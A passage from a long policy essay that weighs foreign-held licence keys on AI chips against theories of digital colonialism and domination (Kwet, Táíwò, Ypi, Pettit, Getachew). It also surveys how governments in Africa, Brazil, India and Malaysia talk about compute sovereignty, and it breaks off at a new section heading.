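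Locks on AI chips could still lead to high prices and surveillance. If an international agreement banned chips without locks, the few manufacturers of approved chips would have a captive market and could raise prices. And the more precisely the keys to those locks are meant to protect citizens, the more the key holder needs to know about who uses which chips inside the country.

Kwet's case is weakest where he infers political leverage from market share. Most of his examples show companies lobbying and selling, and lobbying against Linux is fairly ordinary corporate behavior. The Nayara and Adobe episodes are better evidence of such leverage, because in both a foreign government's decision affected people through their software supplier.

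Kwet also concentrates on the United States, which he calls "the supreme tech empire". That focus fits Brazil better than Ghana or Zambia, where Chinese companies run data centres. But the argument doesn't require the foreign power to be American, since control from Beijing would give the same leverage as control from Washington.

Kwet's *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* (2022) describes foreign companies as investing in South African infrastructure to secure long-term dominance of the market. Naidoo (2025), a professor of information systems in Johannesburg, likens the result to the country's historic loss of land, because South Africans do not own the code or the infrastructure. Buying back the code and infrastructure would end the commercial dependence that both describe, but it would not be enough if someone else could still control the hardware through a built-in key.

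### Why data colonialism is a different complaint

Kwet's thesis is easy to confuse with data colonialism, which Couldry and Mejias proposed at about the same time in *Data colonialism* (2018). They argue that companies now take data from people's lives as colonisers once took land, and they mean this literally. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they describe it as a new appropriation of resources "on a par with the landgrab" that began historical colonialism. They see it happening to people in Chicago as well as Lagos, and they examine China as well as the West. They fault Kwet for writing almost entirely about American companies and for neglecting how colonial thinking shapes knowledge and data.

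Kwet's version of the argument is more useful for keys than Couldry and Mejias's, because he objects to outsiders' control of the machines, which is what a key gives them. Couldry and Mejias object to the taking of data, and a keyholder takes none. If Ghana kept every citizen's data inside the country and barred companies from profiting from it, that would meet much of the complaint about data colonialism, but a foreign keyholder would still have control over the machines.

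The digital colonialism argument applies indirectly to AI compute. Data is worth little until somebody processes it, so a country that cannot rely on its own chips has more reason to send its data to a foreign cloud. Keyholders may also want proof that the chips are not running mass surveillance, and the obvious proof is a record of what the chips have run.

### African, Latin American and Asian versions

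Activists developed these ideas alongside academics. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) traces earlier precedents and credits digital rights activists from the Global South with a large part in the critique. Regional versions of the critique identify different harms, which affects what each implies about a key.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, argues that Western AI suits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent "dependent on Western software and infrastructure" (Birhane 2020). These harms would occur even if no foreign supplier ever cut off access. Her argument is about AI products, so it needs to be extended to cover chips. A developer in Accra who cannot be sure that local chips will run next month has one more reason to resell an American service instead of building a product. But locked chips that ran without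 interruption might help local developers a good deal if the alternative was having no chips.

Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, is more concerned with who benefits from AI. In *The New Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that AI draws on the labour and natural resources of poor countries while its benefits go mainly to rich ones, a pattern set by colonialism. On this view, a lack of compute is part of a wider inequality. Her argument does not settle who should control compute, because cheap and plentiful chips under foreign control might narrow the gap in wealth while widening the gap in power.

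The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte takes up Quijano's theme in a 2019 article on data and the coloniality of power, arguing that turning life into data imposes one way of knowing the world and pushes out others. Couldry and Mejias summarise the harm as continuing violence against the knowledge of women, Indigenous peoples and ethnic groups. Ricaurte's argument is about knowledge and applies to compute only by extension. It becomes relevant when keyholders decide what counts as abuse, because they will use categories formed in their own capitals. National governments have often treated Indigenous peoples the same way, so her argument gives a ministry in Mexico City no better claim to the key.

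According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), the Brazilian political scientist Fernando Filgueiras describes the push for AI sovereignty in Latin America as a game between dependence and decolonisation, and points to the region's reliance on foreign infrastructure. The American chip rule of November 2026 is a fair example, since it makes Brazil choose between quick delivery and domestic ownership.

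Parminder Jeet Singh and Anita Gurumurthy developed an economic version of the argument at IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru, India. Singh has argued that a poor country which gives away its data will have to buy back the intelligence that foreign firms extract from it, much as colonies bought back their own cotton as cloth. He wants communities to hold collective rights over data about them, and developing countries to build their own digital industries. In 2020, Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami also traced the power of the largest firms to what they learn from data, which allows them to direct suppliers and workers they do not employ.

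Both write mainly about data and treat compute as what makes data valuable. A farming community that owned its crop records would still need chips to learn anything from them. If a foreign body could stop the community from using those chips, its right to the records would lose some of its value, but it could still refuse to hand them over.

By contrast, *Resistance Technologies* (2025) explicitly lists control over "data and computational resources" among the foundations of digital colonialism, beside cables and satellites. It also recommends building tools against surveillance in the Global South because, it argues, colonial control and surveillance go together. That argument would not support a government that wanted chips to surveil its citizens.

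### "Sovereign" AI and oil concessions

Companies now sell "sovereign" AI to governments worried about dependence. Yew and colleagues read the posts about sovereignty on Nvidia's corporate blog up to December 2025, along with material from large cloud companies and model developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and the company was working with more than ten governments to build it, including those of India and Thailand. Buyers get Nvidia's hardware, often with its software and training.

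A country that owns its machines may still have to keep paying for that software. Commercial use of Nvidia's NeMo tools for building AI models requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per chip per year, according to Yew and colleagues. For the two thousand chips in Accra, that would come to $9 million a year before any discount. Customers can avoid this commercial fee by using other software, but switching software would not free them from an operating licence enforced inside the chip.

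Yew and colleagues compare the sale of sovereign AI with the concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil in parts of the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to present the company as a nation builder. In Iran, the company that is now BP responded to disputes about its position with formulas for calculating royalties. The formulas let Iranian officials argue about their country's share but kept British control of the oil out of the discussion.

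Later contracts gave the producing countries more formal authority, but many could not examine what the companies were doing. The companies had trained local workers to operate equipment and did most of the engineering and research elsewhere. The same could happen with keys. A treaty might make Ghana the legal owner of its chips and give a Ghanaian regulator one of the signatures without anyone in Accra being able to open a chip and check for another, undisclosed key.

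Yew and colleagues describe two limits to the comparison with oil companies. AI companies offer to supply something rather than take what is already in the ground, and they describe AI as something every country can produce, whereas oil is found only in certain places. Yew and colleagues add that the offer can hide the extraction of data and energy from the countries being supplied.

A state that hosts a data centre whose chips need a foreign-held licence key is in a worse position than an oil producer. Oil companies needed Iran's oil in particular, while many countries can supply land and electricity for a data centre. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, it still had the oil, although a British-led boycott stopped it from selling much. A government that seized a locked data centre would have chips that stopped working when the licence ran out. However, AI hardware ages quickly,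 so a bad bargain over chips might last five or ten years, compared with the sixty-year term of Iran's original oil concession, signed in 1901.

Yew and colleagues also suggest that a cloud company exercises a kind of sovereignty when it ends a customer's access. They draw on the political theorist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules stop applying. They cite Microsoft, which withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Defenders of foreign control over compute could fairly cite this example in their favor, since a foreign company used its power against mass surveillance.

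### Slobodian on middlemen and the word "empire"

The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks critics of technology now rely too heavily on the language of empire. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he objects that they picture an outside coloniser facing a colonised population, when real empires ruled through local authorities and middlemen, known as compradors, and traded as well as plundered. Poor countries have also worried for decades that a multinational might punish them by leaving. Calling this sort of power an empire "adds little analytically", he writes, though it does no harm and may rouse people to act.

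Slobodian also objects that people hardly notice companies harvesting their data, while nobody could overlook colonial rule. This objection has force against Couldry and Mejias, but not against the argument about foreign control of the keys to AI chips, because a hospital's staff would notice at once if its chips stopped.

The charge about middlemen is unfair to the most important writers here. Nkrumah argued that the rulers of neo-colonial states get their authority from foreign backers instead of their people, and that the backers can sacrifice one such government and install another. Cardoso and Faletto made local alliances central to their account of dependency. Kwet describes American companies "partnering with corporate and state elites in the South", and Birhane, in *Algorithmic Colonisation of Africa*, observes that the start-ups promoting AI solutions in Addis Ababa, Lagos and Nairobi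 are led by people from both inside and outside the continent.

The objection to a foreign key is stronger when local rulers act as middlemen. An autocrat who needs foreign signatures to keep the country's computers running has a strong reason to please the signatories, which gives them a reason to keep signing. The key would then help keep in power the ruler it was supposed to restrain. British indirect rule had a similar defect, because a chief who depended on the colonial governor had less need to satisfy his own people.

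Slobodian's doubt about the label is harder to answer. A critic can object to a foreign-held key on grounds of accountability alone, without calling it "colonial". The word mainly adds historical evidence. Britain, France and the United States have controlled other peoples' infrastructure before, often while claiming to protect them, and how they used that control suggests how they might use a key. But the argument from past conduct is only as strong as the resemblance between those cases and the present one. It would be much weaker against a key held by Uruguay, or by an international body with African judges.

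### Táíwò on African agency

In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University, supports decolonisation in the sense of a colony becoming self-governing, but rejects the later project of purging former colonies of every idea and institution with a colonial past. He thinks this project treats constitutions and individual rights as European, although Africans have argued for them and adapted them for generations. He also says it explains everything by colonialism and leaves out the choices Africans have made. Couldry and Mejias report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli raised a related worry about technology, warning that crude talk of colonialism places formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency".

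Táíwò's criticism also applies to AI chips, though he was not writing about them. If Ghana's parliament debated a shared lock and accepted it in exchange for better access to hardware, anyone who called the result colonial would be disregarding the parliament's decision. African states accept outside limits on their governments when they join regional courts. A rule against spying on citizens is also not foreign to Africa just because Europeans have one too.

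The best reply uses Táíwò's own distinction. The objection to a foreign key is a claim to the self-government he defends, because it holds that Ghanaians should be able to decide how their own chips run. It does not require anyone to reject AI or human rights. Whether the parliament's consent settles the matter then depends on what alternatives it had and whether it can reverse its decision. A handful of companies make advanced chips, and if all of them fitted the lock, refusing it might mean going without advanced chips.

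The decision could also be hard to reverse, because the key's public half stays in the chip permanently. A parliament that accepted the lock in 2027 would bind the one elected in 2032, unless the keyholders agreed to release the chips or the country bought new ones. Táíwò's call for critics to respect agency applies to the later parliament as much as to the earlier one.

His criticism does defeat the cruder objection that a check on a ruler is colonial simply because foreigners hold it. It also means that a president who uses AI to track opposition politicians can't excuse that choice by pointing to who built the software or what Britain did a century ago.

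### Control by the people and control by the government

Kwet wants to place control "directly into the hands of the people" rather than their government's. He favours free software and hardware under public and personal ownership. One of his examples in the Mail & Guardian is FreedomBox, a "personal cloud" system that lets people share files directly, without a company's data centre. He is also wary of state-run computers, and in the later essay he warned that the South African education department's cloud might eventually be used for invasive surveillance. His standard would rule out a national data centre controlled solely by the president as well as one controlled by Washington.

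His remedy is hard to apply to AI compute. A family can keep a small server in a cupboard, but training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place, with a large power supply and permanent staff. At that scale, "the people" can control compute only through an institution, such as a parliament, a court, a university consortium or a cooperative, and a ruler could take over any of these.

Indian policymakers faced the same difficulty with data. In 2020 a government committee that included Singh proposed that communities should hold rights over data about them and exercise those rights through trustees, which could be government bodies. The 1962 United Nations resolution on natural resources, which Yew and colleagues cite as a model for data, similarly gives permanent sovereignty over resources to "peoples and nations" and requires them to use it for the well-being of the people, but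 governments sign the contracts.

A government can use the digital colonialism argument to refuse a foreign key, but not to justify holding all the keys itself. A key held inside the country, by a body that neither the president nor a foreign state controls, would be much closer to what Kwet wants than a foreign veto or a government monopoly. Governments that speak of digital sovereignty do not always want such a body. As The Ideas Letter points out, the most effective efforts to bring the internet under national control have come from authoritarian states, China above all.

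## What governments in Africa, Latin America and Asia say and do

The phrase "digital colonialism" is more common in academic writing than in government documents. Officials in the Global South usually write about sovereignty and dependence, and they use those words for three different complaints: that their countries cannot get enough AI chips, that foreigners own or run the facilities their people rely on, and that outsiders can switch off computing their countries already have.

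Officials often treat a shortage of chips, foreign ownership of compute and the risk of a foreign switch-off as one problem, but the remedies differ. More chips would end a shortage, and local ownership would address foreign ownership. A foreign-held key that can disable the chips increases only the risk of a switch-off. A government that mainly wants more chips might therefore gladly accept chips with such a key if they were cheap, even if it talks a lot about sovereignty.

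### Statements by African governments together

The African Union's executive council of foreign ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. Among the risks, the strategy lists influence from AI developed outside Africa, which "may undermine national sovereignty". The same paragraph also mentions unlawful surveillance of citizens.

The strategy treats computing power as a problem of shortage. It says Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023 and estimates that these met about a tenth of the continent's demand. It calls on foreign "development partners" to help build more.

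African governments were more ambitious at a summit in Kigali on 4 April 2025, where they promised "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI and a $60 billion fund. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* counts 49 of the African Union's 55 members as signatories, though the copy of the text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52. The signatories include Mali and Sudan, both under military rule, so "sovereign" cannot mean "under democratic control". The text never defines the word, so it is unclear whether a data centre in Accra would count as sovereign if Ghanaians owned every chip but someone abroad could shut the chips down.

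A year later, African finance and planning ministers met in Tangier under the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). UNECA's *Draft ministerial statement* (2026) calls on governments to treat the infrastructure behind new technologies as "an essential public good and a strategic sovereign asset", to make broadband cheaper and increase control over data. It attributes "technological dependence" to the storage of most African data outside the region. It proposes private investment, renewable power and regional data centres shared by several countries. Its paragraphs on infrastructure do not address what happens if a supplier cuts a country off.

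Claver Gatete, who heads the commission, made a more economic version of the complaint to the conference. In *Statement by Mr. Claver Gatete at the 58th Session* (2026), the central question is who creates value from African data and who captures it. A keyholder captures none of that value, so answering his question would not settle whether Africa should accept one.

Other African bodies have adopted similar language. According to AlgeriaTech, more than 50 ministers signed a declaration on telecommunications sovereignty in Algiers on 30 March 2026. The African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed AI on 16 April. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* reports that the council stressed Africa's need to control AI. The council deals with coups and wars, so it would be a natural place to ask who should be able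 to disable a government's AI. The institute itself recommends investing in power, connectivity and computing.

African data protection regulators set the strictest condition. In a declaration from Abidjan, they welcomed foreign money and technical help only if it created no new dependency incompatible with the continent's sovereignty, according to APAnews' *Africa adopts five-year roadmap for digital sovereignty*. Taken literally, this would rule out subsidised chips with a foreign-held key. But the regulators do not buy the chips, and their recommendations were about data.

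### Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa

National governments have been blunter about American companies. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Pushing Back from Big Tech*, a report for the news site Rest of World, found that Africa's four biggest tech economies had all drafted AI strategies admitting that they depend too much on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. iAfrica's longer version of the story adds that the Nigerian, Egyptian and Kenyan strategies describe this dependence as a threat to security and sovereignty.

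OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists Kenya's and Nigeria's AI strategies as adopted in 2025, and Egypt's as adopted in 2020 and updated in 2025. South Africa is further behind. Its communications department published a draft policy on 10 April 2026 but withdrew it the same month, after readers found that some of its citations were fakes generated by the AI tools used to write it.

A "threat to security" could mean spying, a sudden price rise or a loss of access. These governments are asking for local storage, local talent and better contract terms, which suggests that they are thinking mostly about data and price. Rachel Adams, who published a book on AI and inequality in 2025, told Rest of World that digital sovereignty in Africa "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". She would settle for measures such as tighter control of sensitive data and clearer accountability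 for foreign providers.

Nigeria's position is less hostile than its language about dependence implies. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* points out that Google donated money to Nigeria's AI strategy, which classes Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems". A ministry with a small budget may have had good reasons to take the money, but a government that lets a supplier help pay for its strategy is unlikely to challenge that supplier over a chip lock.

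African governments can refuse foreign terms when they have something the other side wants. iAfrica reports that Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected US-linked agreements that would have moved their citizens' health data abroad. But foreign suppliers have the stronger bargaining position on AI chips, because they hold the scarce goods.

South Africa hopes to bargain by staying out of the rivalry between the great powers. Its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said in August 2026 that the country would align with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI*). Priyal Singh, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, told Al Jazeera that he also expects competition between suppliers to give African states more room for manoeuvre (the report appears in Dominican Republic Post, 2026, *Who will control Africa’s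 AI infrastructure, and at what cost?*). This strategy works while a country is choosing what to buy, but once it has bought chips with an embedded key, changing its diplomatic alignment does not affect who holds that key.

### Cassava in South Africa and a stalled project in Kenya

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the best-known attempt to build AI computing in Africa under African leadership. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026) puts its investment programme at $700 million. In March 2026 Cassava launched an "AI factory", a data centre designed for AI, in South Africa with Nvidia's chips. According to Awonusi's *The grid inside the grid* (2026), it promised high-performance computing for local businesses, data that stays in Africa and models for local languages.

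These are real gains for a researcher in Johannesburg who used to rent machines in Europe. South Africa also keeps considerable control, since its courts and police have authority over the building, its data protection law applies there, and its national grid supplies the electricity.

Outsiders also have influence over Cassava. Its head office is in London, so it is subject to British law, and in 2024 it raised money from investors including Google and the US government's development finance agency. The US government could block the next shipment of chips, and Nvidia could stop supporting its software. But the chips already installed can keep running without regular approval from the British or US government. Requiring an operating licence would remove that advantage, even if Cassava's owners, staff and location stayed the same.

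Awonusi worries more about electricity than about foreign control. Data centre operators in South Africa increasingly buy solar power from private plants and send it over public lines, which still need expansion. Awonusi fears that AI facilities could become enclaves with reliable power in a country short of grid capacity. Such an enclave could serve the population badly even if the government owned it.

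In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. By May 2026 the talks had stalled because the companies wanted the government to guarantee payments for computing capacity. President William Ruto also warned that the project would need a lot of extra electricity. Kenyan officials say the talks are continuing.

Kenya balked at the cost and the power demand, but there is little sign that it objected to foreign ownership. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Jane Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the US and Kenya should go further and sign a formal technology agreement. If Kenya negotiates one, it would be an obvious place to demand notice before any cut-off.

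Cassava's industry wants more governments to commit money in advance. UNECA's *African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic security and continental integration* (2026) reports that the head of Cassava's data centre business called for AI factories across the continent at a round table in Tangier, where participants also heard a call for governments to become "anchor clients". Governments that do so may find it hard to leave their provider. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jani (2026) uses research in Kenya to argue that policies made in the name of digital sovereignty sometimes deepen dependence.

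Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, said in February 2026 that some North African countries had built data centres and then handed their management to outside companies. By her standard, these countries had control on paper but lacked "meaningful control".

### Brazil

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has raised concerns about AI and sovereignty at several summits. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was leading to an "oligopoly of knowledge" in the hands of a few companies from even fewer countries. In September 2025 he warned the leaders of BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, that countries without digital sovereignty would be vulnerable to foreign manipulation, but said he was not calling for technological isolation.

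Brazil's AI plan of July 2024 proposed spending 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years, including on a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Two state-owned companies, Serpro and Dataprev, also run a "sovereign" government cloud in their own Brazilian data centres. Brazilian public employees manage the machines, although much of the technology comes from American cloud companies. This gives Brazil more protection than an ordinary cloud account, since those companies cannot simply cut off access, but the government still depends on them for updates and spare parts.

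The Brazilian government's policy on private data centres is much more welcoming to foreigners. In September 2025 Lula signed a provisional measure called Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, companies had to use clean energy, offer at least 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market and put 2% of the value of their equipment purchases into research in Brazil. The measure lapsed in February 2026 while a bill to replace it was still in the Senate.

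Redata would have brought Brazil some computing time and research money, but its main conditions did not address who could shut the machines down. A data centre could have met all of them even if the US government had the power to switch it off.

Brazil's courts have dealt more directly with the risk of a foreign government cutting off services. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup. Washington accused him of censorship and arbitrary detention, while Brazil's government saw the sanctions as an attack on its judiciary. Brazilian banks risked American penalties if they kept serving him.

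The following month another Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign laws and orders have no automatic effect in Brazil. Companies there could no longer assume that an order from Washington justified cutting off a Brazilian customer. Brazil can enforce the ruling against banks and cloud companies because they have offices and money there, but a foreign keyholder might have neither. Dino could order the chips' owner to keep running them, but he could not make anyone abroad sign the licence the chips need to run.

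The United States lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December 2025. The episode complicates the argument for giving foreign governments control over a country's AI compute to protect its citizens, because the US government also said it was defending Brazilians' rights.

### India after the Nayara cut-off

When the European Union announced sanctions on the refiner Nayara, India's government objected the same day. "India does not subscribe to any unilateral sanction measures," the foreign ministry said. The statement was about sanctions and the energy trade. It could not have been about software, because Microsoft did not suspend Nayara's email until four days later.

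A push for Indian software followed. In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for Indian operating systems, cybersecurity and AI. In September the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced he was moving his documents and spreadsheets to Zoho, an Indian company. The education ministry also told its staff to use Zoho's office software.

The Nayara case does not explain all of this, though it gave supporters of Indian software a very good example. Zoho had already won the contract for central government email in 2023, and by August 2025 India was also in a bitter tariff dispute with Washington. Changing email provider is relatively easy, and Nayara did it within days, but India has no comparable replacement for Nvidia's best chips.

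The Indian government's main response to the shortage of compute is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Indian companies buy and operate the chips, and the state subsidises the price for start-ups and researchers. By early 2026 the scheme offered about 38,000 processors, many of them Nvidia's, for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

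This arrangement gives India cheap computing from domestic operators who are subject to Indian courts, so a foreign-held key would affect this kind of computing most.

India is courting foreign operators. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served customers around the world from Indian data centres. Google had already promised $15 billion for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. These facilities bring construction work and tax revenue from suppliers, and India can regulate them, but the companies that run them are also subject to US government authority.

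India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi that month. Modi included national sovereignty among his principles for AI and explained it mainly as people's right to their own data. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China endorsed, focused on wider access to AI.

In the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. India presumably hopes for more reliable supplies and more investment in its own chip industry. However, membership does not guarantee easy access. Singapore joined before India, and in November 2026 the United States still required a licence for its chip imports.

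### Malaysia

Malaysia has even less room to resist, because foreign companies have made it one of Asia's main locations for data centres. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within a day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture. The US government had recently warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export controls.

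Two months later, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send advanced American AI chips on to another country. Malaysian officials administered the permit under Malaysian law, but it also served a goal of the US government. In October 2025, Malaysia announced a sovereign AI cloud worth 2 billion ringgit (nearly $500 million).

The American licensing rule of November 2026 applied to Malaysia despite its cooperation. A Malaysian official could reasonably conclude that a seat among the keyholders would be better than the present arrangement, in which Washington makes the decisions and Malaysia enforces them. Another could conclude that Washington already has power over Malaysia's new chips, and that a key would add a way to stop its existing ones.

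### The BRICS statement of July 2025

BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. BRICS includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, China, Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders called for a global system of AI rules "with the United Nations at its core". They defended each country's right to regulate AI at home and to benefit from it, and asked for fairer access to technology and more help for poorer countries.

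The text puts shortage, market power and regulation under one heading, sovereignty, which may be how such different governments managed to agree. China sells chips and cloud services to other members, so it has no interest in a text that treats foreign supply as colonial. India wants American investment, but all the members could sign a demand for access.

These governments' emphasis on the United Nations suggests that, if anyone proposed a shared key, they would object less to an international body in which they all had seats than to a group that the United States had picked. But their support for UN rules does not mean they would consent to a UN body that could stop a member's chips.

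### Which governments object to the power to switch off

China has made the most direct objection to an off-switch in AI chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. American legislators had proposed compulsory location checks that May. Nvidia denied that its chips contained a kill switch and argued that building one would be dangerous. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They could do so because Huawei and other Chinese firms make substitutes, which no firms in Africa or Latin America do.

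Cuba complains about cut-offs it has experienced itself. Its reports to the United Nations on the American embargo list software and online services that Cubans cannot use. In October 2025, 165 states, including Brazil, India and South Africa, voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution against the embargo. The vote shows wide opposition to unilateral sanctions, the usual legal reason for a cut-off, but the resolution is about trade in general.

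India and Brazil fall between these two and the African governments. Both have objected to foreign sanctions that affected companies or officials at home, and both are building domestic alternatives, but neither has a stated policy against off-switches in AI chips.

The plainest warning for Africa comes from a non-government source, the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship. It writes that when a country's banking or identity systems run on servers abroad, "the power to switch them off sits outside the continent". It argues that Africa should own its digital resources, which would address control by foreign cloud companies but not control through a key held abroad.

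No government in Africa, Latin America or developing Asia appears to have taken a public position on systems whose keys are shared among several parties. That is understandable, since nobody has built such a system and most of these governments are still trying to obtain chips. But designers have already proposed a role for them, with smaller states sharing one key as a bloc.

African governments would find that role difficult. Hilda Barasa, a policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute in Kenya, favours regional computing because no single African country has enough computing work to justify building alone. But she also told Rest of World that coordination is costly and that governments always have an incentive to make their own deals with foreign suppliers. If they struggle to share a data centre, they would probably find it even harder to decide together, before a licence ran out, whether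 to stop a neighbour's chips.

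## Whether a well-meant foreign veto can be legitimate

A foreign keyholder might use its power well, signing every licence that a hospital or bank needed and refusing only when a ruler used the chips against the population. Even then, some accounts of colonialism and freedom imply that Ghanaians would have grounds for complaint.

### Ypi on unequal terms

The political theorist Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism would be wrong even if colonial powers had not massacred people, enslaved them and taken their land, because it creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". The rules may be unequal in their content, in how they were made, or in both. A colonial government could therefore pass generous laws and still wrong the people under them by denying them an equal part in making those laws.

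Ypi compares this to forced marriage. Parents push their daughter into marrying a man who drinks and rules the house harshly. They later regret it, end the marriage and push her into another, with a richer and more sophisticated man. The second husband is better, but the parents have wronged her in the same way again because she still had no say. Unlike the second husband, a keyholder does not replace the ruler. It blocks the ruler's harmful uses of compute without asking the people he rules, and in doing so it also blocks uses that benefit them.

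Consent could cure the wrong, but Ypi requires that the parties negotiate in good faith and that neither be able to impose its offer by force, since such an offer is really a threat. European traders often failed to meet these conditions because they bargained with people who had come to depend on goods the Europeans had introduced, such as alcohol and guns. The parties may also understand the terms differently. The English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi had Maori chiefs give up sovereignty, while the Maori text had them give up only "the government over their land" and keep their chieftainship. A contract that let keyholders refuse a licence for "serious abuse" could lead to the same quarrel if Accra and the keyholders disagreed about what the phrase meant.

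Her account supports national sovereignty less than its defenders might expect. She does not think states have a basic right to exclude outsiders from their territory, and she thinks a people that refuses a fair offer of association may be acting wrongly. She sees no present injustice in Guadeloupe and Martinique, whose residents are full French citizens with seats in parliament, but she does in formally independent African states that still depend on France. Shared control of Ghana's chips could therefore be acceptable if Ghanaians had a matching share of control over other countries' chips.

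Ypi also leaves open whether outsiders should ever act against a domestic oppressor. She concedes that better results might outweigh the wrong in how the rules were made. By her argument, good results do not remove that wrong, but it does not follow that the wrong always outweighs them.

Laura Valentini objects that Ypi's account is ambiguous about whom colonialism wrongs, and *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (van Wietmarschen 2018) takes up the objection. Whether the victim is individuals, a people or a state matters for AI compute, because a dictator can complain on behalf of the state more easily than on behalf of the people he oppresses. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan hold that the fundamental wrong is the denial of autonomy. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* replies that Ypi was asking a different question, which is what makes colonialism wrong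 in itself.

### Pettit on domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has a different reason for thinking kind treatment is not enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but he has to keep the master in a good mood because the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this domination, meaning exposure to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used, and he defines freedom as its absence.

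A tax office can take people's money without dominating them, because voters and courts can control how it does so. In 1997 Pettit called a power arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affected. His later, more direct test was whether those people controlled the power. A keyholder that merely chose to follow Ghanaians' interests would fail both tests, because it could choose otherwise.

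Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the same standard between countries, arguing that no people should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. Those categories cover nearly every candidate for a foreign keyholder. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he proposed a practical test of whether the representatives of one people can talk straight to those of another, without fear or deference. Ghana would fail this test if its trade minister softened a complaint about cocoa tariffs because a licence was due for renewal, even if the keyholder had never made a threat.

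Pettit's theory is more demanding than Ypi's in one way. Ypi objects mainly to unequal terms, so she might be satisfied if both countries were equally exposed to a shutdown. For Pettit, two countries that could each shut down the other's compute at will might still dominate each other. To avoid that, they would also need rules limiting when either could do it.

### Getachew on anticolonial leaders

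Many leaders of newly independent countries thought about freedom in similar terms. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political scientist Adom Getachew argues that leaders including Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica wanted to remake relations between states as well as build their own, because a new country could not govern itself while stronger ones could dictate to it. Historians had often focused on the second aim, describing these leaders as nation builders who wanted states like Europe's.

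They tried to do this in several ways. In 1960 they won a United Nations declaration that a lack of political or economic preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. In Africa and the Caribbean they tried to build federations too large for outsiders to dominate. In the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order, with better terms of trade and more control over multinational companies.

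The federations show that these leaders would give up sovereignty on the right terms. Ghana's 1960 constitution allowed its parliament to surrender all or part of the country's sovereignty to a union of African states. They would have accepted a key held by such a union, in which Ghana had a vote, more readily than one held in London. But people also feared domination within federations. Jamaicans voted in 1961 to leave the West Indies Federation, which collapsed the next year. They could leave by referendum, but a country with locked chips could leave an agreement and still need the keyholders' signatures.

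Freedom from domination by other states did not protect the opponents whom Nkrumah jailed. Getachew's history explains why Nkrumah's generation of leaders distrusted foreign supervision, but it does not show that their citizens were safe without it.

### Mill and the mandates

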